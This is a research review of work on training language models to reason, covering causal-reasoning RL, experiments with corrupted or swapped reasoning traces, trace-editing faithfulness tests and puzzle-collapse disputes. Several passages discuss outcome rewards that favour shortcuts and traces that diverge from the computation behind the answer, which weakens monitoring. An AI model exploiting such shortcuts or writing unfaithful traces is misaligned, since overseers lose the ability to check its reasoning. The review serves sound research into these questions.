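Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on models that write a reasoning trace. Each problem describes ten two-valued variables, all the arrows between them and all the probabilities. The model must calculate one probability distribution to two decimal places. A correct answer earns 0.8 and correct formatting earns up to 0.2, but the reasoning steps earn nothing. A model that answered 0.72 instead of 0.60 would therefore get only the formatting reward.

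The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on one type of question and tested them on the others, using new graphs from the same generator. The table shows accuracy before and after training, excluding questions where the observation or intervention makes no measurable difference.

| Trained on → tested on | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association → intervention | 16.5% → 43.8% | 51.0% → 87.5% | 89.4% → 97.5% |
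| Intervention → association | 7.2% → 24.3% | 18.6% → 39.7% | 58.7% → 74.1% |
| Intervention → counterfactual | 3.7% → 6.3% | 7.3% → 12.5% | 11.0% → 16.6% |

Questions about interventions are usually harder than questions about associations because they require extra causal knowledge. Here the problem supplies that knowledge, and interventions are easier because the model can ignore the causes of X once X is set and calculate forwards. When X is only observed, the model must work backwards to infer what it can about those causes.

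The transfer from association to intervention may be partly an artefact, because setting X and observing it give the same answer if X has no causes. Lu and colleagues' worked example is such a case. Their generator starts each graph with one to ten variables that have no causes, so such cases are probably common. A model could answer them correctly without distinguishing the two kinds of question. Accuracy on only the questions where the two answers differ would be better evidence of transfer.

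The models still couldn't answer counterfactual questions after training. The standard method uses a twin network, with one copy of the graph for what happened and another for the imagined change. Both copies share chance factors. Lu and colleagues found no attempt to build a twin network in traces from models of different sizes, before or after training. Explaining the method in the prompt didn't help.

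The 7B model trained on interventions scored 65.9% on all 8,000 counterfactual test questions, but only 12.5% on the 712 where careful reasoning makes a measurable difference. The overall score alone would have hidden this failure. If careful reasoning mattered on a similarly small share of the counterfactual training questions, a crude method would have earned most of the available reward. This is close to the condition under which outcome rewards provably favour shortcuts.

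### Why starting skill mattered

Larger models started with better reasoning, and training built on it. Before training, the 3B model worked through the probabilities but rarely succeeded. After training, it mostly gave an answer without calculation. In one set of 80 traces, the share without an explicit sum over the other variables rose from 36% to 80%. If attempts with written calculations almost never earn a reward, the algorithm does little to reinforce them.

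The 7B model kept its calculations and made fewer mistakes in them. In that set of traces, the share with an error in the derivation, such as a wrongly assumed independence, fell from 40% to 16%. The language model o4-mini judged the traces and agreed with a human check in 25 of 30 cases. Rewarding only the answer can therefore make traces more valid. In the chess experiments, however, answer rewards made the traces less accurate. The results probably differ because a model can find a good move without writing accurate win rates, whereas a faulty derivation rarely produces the right probability to two decimal places. Testing whether the written steps cause the answer would require editing them.

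Lu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the correct answers. When tested on the same type of question they were trained on, models of 7B and above did better with reinforcement learning on associations and interventions, but worse on counterfactuals. The 3B model did worse with reinforcement learning on every type. In the main comparison, however, the supervised models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The untrained 32B model, when allowed to write out its reasoning, beat the supervised 32B versions on both associations and interventions, so much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning may come from being able to work through the problem in writing.

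### Causal models written as programs

To generate training problems, Astorga and colleagues have a language model write small causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program with one variable changed gives the correct answer to an intervention question. For a counterfactual question, another program lists the hidden conditions that fit what happened, makes the change and reruns the causal model under each condition. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of the results. *Executable Counterfactuals* had already used programs to train causal reasoning, but with graphs from fixed templates.

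The training programs used meaningless four-letter names, so knowledge of the world couldn't help. A 3B Qwen model attempted the problems and was then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. This method again rewards only answers, but the model must give the values of all the variables, which makes guessing difficult. The table shows accuracy on new programs with one to ten variables.

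| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

About half the gain carried over to the medical programs, none of which appeared in training. On these programs, the trained model still did worse than a slightly larger, newer model without this training. Every untrained model did better with medical names than with meaningless ones. Familiar names may help them recall what usually happens, as we would expect if the parrots argument is right, but the medical programs may also just be simpler.

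The skill also carried over to new wording. When the test described the medical models in sentences instead of code, the untrained model averaged 12% correct over the ten sizes. A model trained on meaningless code averaged 31%, while one trained on meaningless sentences averaged only 19%, even though the test used sentences. Training on code and then on sentences gave 34%, but used twice as much training data. Accuracy still fell steeply with size, and the model trained on both got about 20% right with ten variables.

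Their curriculum trained the model on programs with two, four, six and then eight variables. With the same number of questions, it beat training on only the easiest or only the hardest programs. It also beat a version in which the untrained model attempted all the problems at the start and was then trained on its correct solutions from easy to hard. Both versions present problems in the same order, so order alone can't explain the difference. Under the curriculum, the model attempts the harder problems after it has improved, which presumably gives it more correct solutions to learn from. Staged help has the same advantage when successes are rare.

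### A model that sets its own problems

Unlike the three training studies so far, *CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) scores individual steps, using a program that contains the rules of a field. CoEvo is from the team behind CausalOPD and uses the same three fields, but replaces the teacher model with this program. One 8-billion-parameter model both invents the problems and solves them.

To invent a problem, the model picks a hidden cause, such as a stuck valve, and follows the rules forwards to its effects. The stuck valve makes a coil cold, and the coil cools the supplied air. The program checks that the observable effects point to only one cause, and fixed templates turn them into text. The model then tries several times to reason backwards from the effects to the cause. This works because following known rules forwards is easier than choosing between possible causes.

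The program marks every step as passing, breaking a rule or falling outside its rules. When two attempts contradict each other, the model must name the rule and the observation that would settle the dispute, and the program checks both. Disagreement between attempts shows where the model is unsure, but only the program's verdicts affect the reward.

For each problem it invents, the model receives

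v · (1 + α · ψ)

where v is 1 for a valid problem and 0 for an invalid one, α is a fixed weight, and ψ is the share of steps on which the attempts disagreed and the program could decide. With α = 0.5, a valid problem with decidable disputes on two of its eight steps would earn 1.125. This rewards problems at the edge of the model's ability without asking the model to judge how hard they are. Once accuracy is high enough and disagreement falls, new problems add one more link to chains the model has mastered.

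After eight rounds, 82.1% of the model's traces counted as correct from start to finish, compared with 71.4% for the best proprietary model. CausalOPD reached 83.2% with a much larger teacher. The model only matched the best competitor at identifying the root cause, so the rewards again improved the steps more than the answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that it did better than the others on categories of industrial and clinical problems not seen in training. However, the program can only check a step against its rules, so a trace with no violations isn't necessarily correct. The problems also only require the model to identify what caused the observations, so they don't show whether it could predict the effect of replacing the valve.

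### When nobody states the graph

All four training methods supply reliable causal rules, either in the problem or in the program that checks the answers. Questions at different levels usually require different knowledge, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a full description removes this difference. Astorga and colleagues say their results don't guarantee that a model has learned mechanisms that hold everywhere.

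Outside such tests, someone has to find out which graph is right. In the supplement example, 72% of takers avoid flu. A different population could have the same records of supplements and flu with no common cause, if the supplement itself protected people. In that population, 72% would avoid flu if everyone were given the supplement, instead of 60%. Being able to calculate with a stated graph doesn't help anyone choose between these two graphs.

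Chang and Geng prove a version of this for rewards. If the reward depends only on observed values of X and Y, it can't rule out a direct effect when the real explanation is a hidden common cause. An agent can get the missing evidence by setting X itself, as long as its choice doesn't depend on the usual causes of X. For the supplement, that would mean a randomized trial. Corr2Cause is closer to this problem than the training tasks are, because the model has to work out the causes, but it still gives the model reliable statements about which variables are correlated.

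A model trained on stated causal graphs could still be useful to a researcher who already knows the relevant causes and needs to work out the effect of an intervention. But it could answer every such question correctly yet overlook other possible differences between people who take a supplement and people who don't.

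## Experiments that train on invalid reasoning

Rewarding valid steps makes sense if valid steps teach a model to solve problems. In that case, invalid steps should teach it less. Researchers can test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems and correct answers, but corrupting the reasoning steps for one of them.

The test needs a program that can check every step, since nobody can check thousands of English traces by hand. It also works best with small models trained from scratch, because a large model may already be able to do the task and could then do well regardless of what the new traces contained.

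### Searches of the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces record the work of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps one list of cells it has found and another of cells it has finished exploring. It always explores next the cell *n* with the lowest value of

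f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The free cell (1, 4) is one move from the start and two from the goal, so the trace contains the line "create 1 4 c1 c2" when A\* finds it and "close 1 4 c1 c2" when A\* explores it. A checking program replays these operations and rejects the trace if, for example, it enters a wall or leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

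For the corrupted version, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped the traces between problems, so each maze came with a search of an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path through the original maze. The table shows how often the models found a legal path to the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest. The first two kinds of test maze have no loops, but the other two can.

| Training mazes and traces | Corridors | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
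|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, no trace | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Corridors, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Corridors, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they found about as many paths as the other models and sometimes far more. A second pair of models, trained on random walls from a different random start, gave the same ranking. In a smaller experiment, mixing correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than using only one kind. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that traces help because they are consistent rather than correct.

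Swapped traces still contain useful information. A model trained from scratch doesn't know that (1, 3) is next to (1, 4), but it can learn this from a search of any maze on the grid. A model trained without traces has to learn it from the paths alone, which may explain part of its poor result.

Swapped traces also lost their advantage over no traces when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. After training on corridor mazes with correct traces, it solved 99.3% of the long-corridor mazes, compared with 78.2% after training with no traces and 76.6% with swapped traces. Swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of the five kinds of maze tested. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with those of the small models, but the content of the traces clearly mattered on long corridors. They also note that Qwen's earlier training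 may have included mazes.

### School arithmetic with a known solution

Mazes are very different from the word problems people usually have in mind when they talk about models reasoning. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced iGSM, a program that generates problems in the style of school mathematics and records which quantities depend on which. They trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and found that the models could also solve problems with more. They attribute this to "true generalization" rather than memorized templates. According to the paper's slides, the models also plan, working out internally which quantities a question requires and in what order to compute them, and so find the shortest solution.

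Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objected that the problems were "extremely unnatural". They are certainly odd. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives this example: Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

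All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The solution takes five operations:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18
2. Manatees per salt marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16
5. Organs per salt marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14

The walruses are irrelevant. The totals in steps 4 and 5 don't appear in the problem, so the model has to infer that it needs them. A program can check whether each step of a trace uses the right earlier quantities and correct arithmetic, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

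### Right answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on such problems, again with up to 15 operations. They trained one model only on valid traces. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

Of the 750 invalid traces behind that last figure, 352 didn't parse, for example because they used an undefined letter. Another 119 contained a wrong value that had no effect because it was later multiplied by zero. In 234 cases, the model used the wrong quantity or method but got the right value.

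The checker may be too strict about some of those 234. If the model added the number of manatees to the number of ilea in step 4, instead of the number of salivary glands, the checker would reject the step. A teacher might accept it, because the problem says that the two numbers are equal. In other cases the values match only by coincidence, and the published counts don't distinguish these from the justified substitutions. Even if every one of these steps were justified, about 22% of the correct answers would still have an invalid trace. The checker is also too lenient in one respect, because it doesn't test whether the model chose the right operation. It would accept multiplying 21 by 18 in step 4 if the product were right.

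The link between trace and answer weakened on harder problems, but validity still predicted success. At 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones.

The model was also weaker than the original. On problems with 23 operations, Ye and colleagues reported a correct answer with a valid trace 76.8% of the time, while Puduppully and colleagues got 39.7% with the same recipe. Training for twice as long barely changed this. The 31.6% might therefore be lower for a model that matched the published results.

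### Swapped and shuffled solutions

Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on corrupted traces. For some, they paired each problem with the solution to an unrelated one. For others, they shuffled the words and numbers at the beginning of each solution and left the rest intact. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
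| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Everything shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on solutions to other problems scored 82%, below the 88% for the model trained with no trace. More than half of the test problems in that column need five operations or fewer, and a model can apparently do those without writing anything down. At 20 and 23 operations, the swapped traces gave no benefit, and both models scored close to the 15% or so that a model would get by always answering 0, which is a common answer because any multiplication by zero carries through.

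Shuffling the first tenth of the sentences, by contrast, did not hurt performance, even though it scrambled 21% of the text and no trace passed the check. This is plausible because the first sentence in the manatee problem states that a manatee has 18 ilea, which the model can also read in the question. Later steps stay readable and can hold intermediate results. The checker rejects a trace for a single bad step, so a dataset with no valid traces could contain solutions with one scrambled line or solutions to other problems.

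The results for the 30% shuffle are the clearest evidence that a trace can be useful computation without being a valid derivation. At 15 operations, the model scored 74.9%, three times the score with no trace. A person couldn't follow the beginning of its traces, but the model could evidently use what it wrote. The arithmetic results are evidence against the idea that any consistent text would work, which *Beyond Semantics* alone might suggest. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) provides more evidence against it. Traces almost always helped small models with unfamiliar problems, but replacing the traces' content with dots made the results much worse, so the extra length alone did not account for the benefit.

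### Why swapping worked only in mazes

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tests are hard in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but fill the same grid. The harder arithmetic problems require more operations in sequence, probably more than a transformer can do without writing down intermediate results. A solution to another problem contains none of these results. Accuracy by problem length fits this explanation. The model trained on solutions to other problems solved every four-operation problem in the test, 57% of those with nine operations and 20% of those with fifteen.

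The form of the answer probably matters too. A path lists every move, so a model can work out each move as it writes the answer. The answer to the manatee problem is a single number, so the model has to finish all the work before writing it.

Training on correct traces may also have hurt performance in unfamiliar mazes. A model that imitates a search has to continue it until it reaches the goal, and one mistake can make the search fail. Among models trained on mazes with random walls, malformed text was the first error in 31% of responses after training with correct traces and 4% after training with swapped ones. A model trained on correct searches of corridor mazes solved 5 of 100 problems on an open grid, often writing until it ran out of space. A model trained on swapped traces can write out a search of some familiar maze, stop, and then give its path. It may therefore do better partly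 because it finishes more often.

A fairer comparison would test swapped traces on mazes that need longer searches than any in training. Valmeekam and colleagues ran that test only with correct traces. Accuracy fell from 67.8% on search lengths seen in training to 16.2% on the longest searches, and the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. Mazes and arithmetic therefore show the same pattern when the traces are correct.

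### Whether short solutions show planning

Ye and colleagues trained their models on solutions that left out irrelevant quantities, such as the walruses. The models left them out too, which Ye and colleagues took as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues instead trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem, the model also computed every quantity, adding 2.5 unnecessary ones per trace at 15 operations.

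In the usual problems, the question also always concerns the last quantity in the chain, so a model that only computes towards the end could appear to be planning. To tell the two apart, Puduppully and colleagues kept the problem and changed the question, for instance by asking for the number of salivary glands per manatee. The model should then stop after step 3. In problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with more irrelevant sentences it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the answer to the original question.

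Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality fails this test, but their results seem to support a milder conclusion. A model that always computed to the end of the chain would have added unnecessary steps almost every time, whereas this one left them out in more than 90% of the problems it answered correctly. It evidently selects steps according to the question, though it retains a habit from training. The study also didn't examine the models' hidden states, so it doesn't address that part of the original case for planning.

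### New combinations of familiar steps

Besides corrupting the traces, researchers can test what a model learned from them by keeping the traces correct and changing the problems. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Their models learned two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the trace gives the string after the first.

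The models were perfect on combinations they had practised. But after practising three of the four possible combinations, they got the fourth completely right only 0.01% of the time. When the new combination was to move the first letter to the end twice, the model wrote the correct intermediate string, PPLEA, but almost never the correct answer, PLEAP.

The opposite also happened when a model trained only to change the letters first and then move one of them was tested on the reverse order. It got every answer right, but every trace was wrong. For example, it wrote NCCYR where it should have written PPLEA. Both orders produce CCYRN, so the final answer was still correct. An outcome reward would have given this model full marks, just as it would for cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

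Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and they support this with a theorem:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here *B* is the largest possible loss, *n* is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems. For a combination that never occurred in training, Δ is 1, and the bound is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore allows any result on new combinations, including perfect accuracy, so the case for the mirage depends on the experiments.

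Those experiments used very narrow training data. Training only on four-letter strings doesn't favor the general rule over "always write four letters", and Zhao and colleagues' model failed on strings of three or five. The small transformer that learned causal chains had a similar problem until its training included chains with some arrows reversed. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models learned a new combination quickly when it made up about 0.015% of the additional training data. They took this as a sign that the models depend on similar patterns in their training data. It could equally mean that the models had already learned both operations and needed only a few examples to combine them.

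Other training can produce models that go well beyond their examples. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small transformer rewarded only for its answers learned to follow chains of links. It trained on problems that needed at most four steps and still succeeded on a test set with problems of up to eleven. The difference in training data is probably the best way to reconcile the two papers, since the full title adds "but Only With the Right Data". Models that fail on one new combination after narrow training may still be able to learn general procedures, though success on one kind of chain doesn't show that they usually do.

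### Rewards after invalid training

Most developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which might repair the damage from bad traces. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by training their maze models further with GRPO. The model trained on correct searches of mazes with random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on such mazes, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on corridors also became more accurate, and its trace validity stayed at about 98%. Rewarding answers can therefore make traces worse even as accuracy improves, as in the chess experiments, but it doesn't always.

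In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) planted realistic mistakes, such as multiplying instead of dividing, in solutions to GSM8K problems and carried each mistake through the later steps. After learning to imitate correct solutions, a pretrained model with a billion parameters solved 43.6% of problems in at least one of two attempts. When every solution it imitated was corrupt, it solved 13.8% on average. After GRPO, it solved about 60% in both cases.

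The drop to 13.8% doesn't isolate the effect of invalid steps, because two of the three kinds of corrupted solution also ended in a wrong answer. The recovery is more informative. GRPO reached only 35.0% without any imitation first, but 69.3% after the model imitated just eight short traces with nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Misra and colleagues think that imitation mainly teaches the model how to lay out a solution, and that it learns the rest from the reward. Eight traces with correct sums led to only 60.9%. Training on wrong sums is unlikely to work better than training on correct ones, so differences of that size may partly be chance.

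These percentages count answers, so it remains open whether the model also unlearned its invalid steps.

### The case against calling traces thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from such experiments that researchers should stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking. They don't deny that traces help the model or that some passages make sense to a reader. But they argue that these passages may make sense by accident, because the model learned from similar-sounding human text, and that nobody should trust an answer because its trace looks convincing. In one of their studies, people who saw a trace were more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right.

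They add evidence from pretrained Llama and Qwen models trained to answer questions, which did better when trained on incorrect traces with correct answers than on correct traces. As an alternative to the language of thought, they propose that a trace works like an addition to the prompt, which can be any text that makes a correct answer more likely, even if people can't understand it.

That description fits the partly shuffled arithmetic traces well. It explains less about why correct traces helped so much more than solutions to other problems, since it gives no way to tell which added tokens will work. In arithmetic, the ones that worked on long problems contained the intermediate results. The evidence also comes largely from one circle of researchers, with Kambhampati an author of the maze, arithmetic and question-answering studies.

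Their advice to check the answer itself is sound wherever that is possible. They would also let developers train traces purely for accuracy, even if the traces stop looking like language. If that happened, a checker would lose useful information about answers that it can't verify directly, and their own line of research helps to measure that loss. If a valid trace leads to a correct answer 94% of the time and an invalid one 32% of the time, a checker that can read the trace can better judge whether the answer is correct.

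### From small models to large ones

Puduppully and colleagues warn, with good reason, against applying their numbers to frontier models. Developers pretrain large models on a great deal of mathematics before training them on traces, and reinforcement learning then uses traces the models generate. No developer would deliberately train a model on solutions to the wrong problems. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but only after training them on the same artificial letter puzzles.

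The small models are more useful for refuting general claims. One trained only on valid traces still wrote invalid ones on the way to correct answers, with no monitor to deceive and no reward for hiding anything. So neither clean training data nor a correct answer guarantees a valid trace. Measuring how often this happens in a large model requires tests on finished models, because results from small models don't always carry over. In the maze experiments, training Qwen3-8B on correct traces worked far better on long corridors than training it on swapped ones, while the two had worked almost equally well for small models trained on the same kind of maze.

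## Tests that alter the problem or the trace

Researchers can test a finished model without knowing how its developer trained it. They can change the problem and see whether the answer changes as it should, change the trace and see whether the answer follows, or measure the computation inside the model. But two finished models usually differ in far more than their rewards. None of the studies below compares step rewards with answer rewards. The closest comparisons are between models before and after reinforcement learning with answer rewards, or between that training and distillation from a larger model's traces.

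### New numbers and irrelevant facts

*GSM-Symbolic*, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, turned GSM8K problems into templates. A program filled in new names and numbers, so memorizing the published answers didn't help. Accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and usually fell when the numbers changed. Adding irrelevant details lowered it more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The models are now two years old, and the study didn't compare ways of training them.

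*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods in the same way, by adding irrelevant numbers to 500 competition problems. One problem asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0), where f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2), and the altered version adds that a = 7 and b = −5. The answer is 14/3 either way. Before reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters lost 39% of its accuracy on the altered problems. After 2,000 updates with GRPO and answer rewards, it lost about 17%.

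Fu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same dataset. The distilled version did better on the original problems, while the version trained with GRPO did better on the altered ones. They conclude that the gains from distillation come largely from spurious correlations. The comparison is fairly well controlled, but that conclusion seems too strong, because a model can solve the original problem by valid steps and still make a mistake when an extra number is added, as people sometimes do.

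Writing out a trace doesn't always protect a model from such changes. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge model rated traces from 0 to 100. Altered prompts lowered the ratings, and correct answers tended to come with highly rated traces. The paper concludes that a trace helps with an altered prompt mainly when the alteration hasn't damaged the trace. But a judge may rate a trace more highly because its answer looks right, so the link between ratings and correct answers is weaker evidence than it seems.

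### Apple's puzzles and the reported collapse

Several of the researchers behind *GSM-Symbolic* also worked on *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which started the best-known dispute about reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* used puzzles that can be made harder without changing in kind. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles were swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of actors and agents across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked every move.

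They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. R1 and V3 share an underlying model, so comparing them shows the effect of the further training that made R1 a reasoning model. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, every model scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they were well below the length limit.

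In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. He was clearly right about one error. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so models had scored zero on cases that no one could solve. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from their revised version. They point out that performance had already mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

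The objection about output limits is weaker, because the collapse begins at seven or eight disks. At ten tokens per move, a list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, but the revised version leaves out everything above 12 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested up to eight disks, and no model ran out of space.

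Lawsen answers that models choose to stop early, citing one that cut its list short to avoid making it too long. That explains some incomplete lists but not wrong moves, and with eight disks the first failure typically came at around move 40 of 255.

When he asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models know the method, but it probably doesn't show that they can work it out themselves, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. Apple's test comes closer to measuring whether models can carry out the method. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, performance still collapsed at about the same point. They found this surprising because following a method should be easier than finding one. It is less surprising if the models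 already knew the method and lost their place while applying it.

### Why a long list can fail suddenly

Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never corrects a mistake.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

This would look like a collapse, although the model is as reliable on each move with nine disks as with five. That is a problem for *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that accuracy would decline gradually if a model really followed an algorithm and abruptly if it relied on pattern matching. The paper reports abrupt declines on nine kinds of puzzle, often of more than 50%, but it also multiplies the chances in the same way for the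 Tower of Hanoi and predicts a sharp drop.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that multiplying independent chances fits real errors poorly. They suggest instead that the model's attention mechanism, which decides how much each earlier token matters, is slightly off. The errors add up over the text until a wrong token wins. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: the noise *r*, and the number *q* of directions in which an error can go. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

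accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²))

where *c* is the length of the task. With *r* at 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The formula fitted many results for Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on tasks such as reversing a list, but it failed completely on one of the eight tasks. It would also explain why always picking the most probable token didn't prevent the collapse in Apple's tests, since errors of this kind don't come from random sampling.

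Accumulated slips can't fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed the river puzzle that needs 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few of them. Each crossing also takes more searching than a Tower of Hanoi move, which follows from a simple rule. The tests don't separate the two explanations.

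They also don't show what current models can do, because the newest models that Utsho and colleagues tested, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, date from 2025. Results have changed very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, another test with unfamiliar problems. It consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and at least two people without special training have solved each game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two 2026 models failed. Opus 4.7 settled on a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 identified a mirror effect in one game but kept switching to other ideas, including Tetris and the Tower of Hanoi.

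The best model scored about 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games at their release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard setup, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These games differ from Apple's puzzles, and the scores don't measure whether traces are valid, but the improvement is a good reason not to treat the failures of 2025 as limits on the models of late 2026.

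### Cutting traces short and inserting errors

A program can check whether a list of moves is valid, but not whether the model used its trace to find them. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut traces short and made the model answer immediately. If a model gives the same answer after one line as after ten, it probably didn't need the rest. They also inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. The answers rarely changed on some tasks and often changed on others. Larger models depended less on their traces on most tasks, perhaps because they could solve more problems without writing anything down. The study compared models of different sizes but did not compare training methods.

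Newer models write much longer traces, which gives them more chances to recover. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the traces of nine open-weight models. They used 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, along with smaller sets from science and logic. At one of five points in a trace, they made one of seven changes:

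- adding a correct step by another model
- paraphrasing everything so far
- inserting random characters
- substituting a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding a false mathematical fact
- substituting the start of a trace about something else

The model then continued eight times from the edited trace, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

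The models nearly always recovered, and larger ones recovered more often. Early edits did more harm than late ones. In a further test, von Recum and colleagues let one model continue another's edited trace, starting 30% of the way through. The table shows how often the result was robust.

| Who continued the trace | Begun by QwQ-32B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
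|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.3% | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.8% | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 65.3% |

The result depended heavily on which model continued the trace and hardly at all on which model wrote the beginning. With most of the trace still to write, a capable model may have solved the problem again.

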